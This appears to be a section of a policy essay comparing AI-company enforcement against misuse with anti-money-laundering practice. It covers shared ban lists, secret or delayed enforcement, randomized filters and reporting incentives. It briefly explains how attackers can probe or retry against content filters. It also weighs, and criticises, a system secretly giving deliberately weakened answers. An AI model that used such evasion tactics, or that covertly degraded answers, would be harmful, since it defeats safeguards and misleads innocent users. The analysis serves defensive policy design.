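A user banned by one AI company can go to another. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose a shared list of people and institutions banned for misuse, modelled on the ways American banks can share information about suspected launderers. A company might also be more willing to ban a paying customer if competitors would not immediately accept them.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose five AI companies each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. Without sharing, almost no honest customers would lose access to all five. If each company enforced the others' bans, about one in 200 would. AMLBot created a similar risk when it labelled every address checked through Antinalysis as criminal and passed the list on.

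The scheme needs a way to correct such mistakes. Feldman and colleagues require human review before a ban but leave the appeals process to each company. Anthropic has an appeal form for closed accounts, but winning an appeal there would not remove someone from a list that other companies had copied.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by sharing evidence instead of conclusions. Anthropic gives other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators of campaigns to copy its models, and information from partners who had seen the same behaviour helped it identify some of the culprits. A company that receives an indicator can check it against its own records before closing an account. This takes more work than using a list of names, and small companies may not have the staff for it.

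### Hiding or delaying enforcement

Banks secretly report suspicious transactions without telling the customers involved. An AI company could similarly mislead someone probing its filters by answering a suspicious request with a deliberately weak reply and no warning. Someone trying to build a weapon might waste months working from that reply.

When a bank secretly reports a customer, the deposit stays in the account. When an AI system secretly weakens an answer, it gives the user bad information, and an honest toxicologist might act on it. Secret enforcement is therefore harder to justify in AI than in banking, especially because most of the people a filter flags are innocent.

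People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, who was the subject of a false laundering report. Dole's case reached the newspapers, but most people in that position never find out.

Delaying account closures also lets an attacker do more with each account. Suppose an attacker sets off 20 flags an hour, and the company closes accounts only in a weekly review so that nobody can tell which request caused the closure. The attacker can reach 1,000 flags in 50 hours with one account, whereas immediate closure would have forced them to use 50 accounts. A bank can wait because it may be able to freeze the money later, but an AI company can't take back the answers it has given.

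A safer compromise is to block a dangerous request at once and tell the user, while keeping the reasons vague. The user can then appeal, but learns little about which part of the request caused the block. Knowing that the request failed is still enough to use the halving method in the theory section.

### Varying the threshold

According to Takáts, American banking rules leave "suspicious" vague on purpose so that launderers can't rely on a simple rule to avoid being reported. AI companies could make their filters similarly hard to predict by changing them often or making them partly random.

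Changing a filter often can make an attacker's earlier results useless, but adding randomness can help an attacker who can easily retry. Suppose a filter with a fixed threshold always blocks a certain dangerous request, while one with a random threshold lets it through 10% of the time. An attacker who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. A launderer would hesitate to try ten times, because each failure could mean a frozen account.

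Random extra checks avoid this problem. The filter keeps its normal threshold, and the company also reviews a random sample of the requests that pass. This review can only increase an attacker's chance of detection. It also avoids the unfairness of random blocking, where two students could ask the same question and only one would get an answer. The drawback is that reviewers see more private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

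### When everyone reports too much

Governments could make AI companies report suspicious users, as they do with banks. But Takáts's "crying wolf" argument would apply here too, because a company would risk a fine for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent user. In the extreme case it would report everyone, and investigators couldn't use the reports to tell attackers from innocent users.

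Suppose an AI company has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95 of the dangerous users and 4,995 of the others (5%). If the company reports only the flagged users, about 1.9% of its reports are correct. If it reports everyone, investigators also receive reports on the five dangerous users the monitor missed and on 94,905 more innocent people, and only 0.1% of the reports are correct.

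A large enough fine makes it worthwhile for the company to report even the users its filter didn't flag. About one in 19,000 unflagged users is dangerous. If a report costs $10 to file and every missed attacker is eventually discovered, reporting all the unflagged users is cheaper than risking the fines once each fine exceeds about $190,000. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. A $40 fee would raise the cost of a report to $50, so the company would report everyone only if the fine exceeded about $950,000.

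Takáts's model also implies, more surprisingly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, so a bank that fails to report a launderer is more likely to get caught, and the same fine deters it more. By this reasoning, a government that is very worried about AI-assisted weapons should be careful about imposing very large fines for missed reports.

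The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found that fines and reports both rose in the United States over about a decade while laundering prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after they were inspected with banks that weren't inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

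The two findings are compatible because inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on the outcome. This is a reason to inspect how AI companies monitor and investigate users rather than fine them for each attacker they miss. Inspectors could also check a sample of the users a company reported or banned and count how many were innocent.
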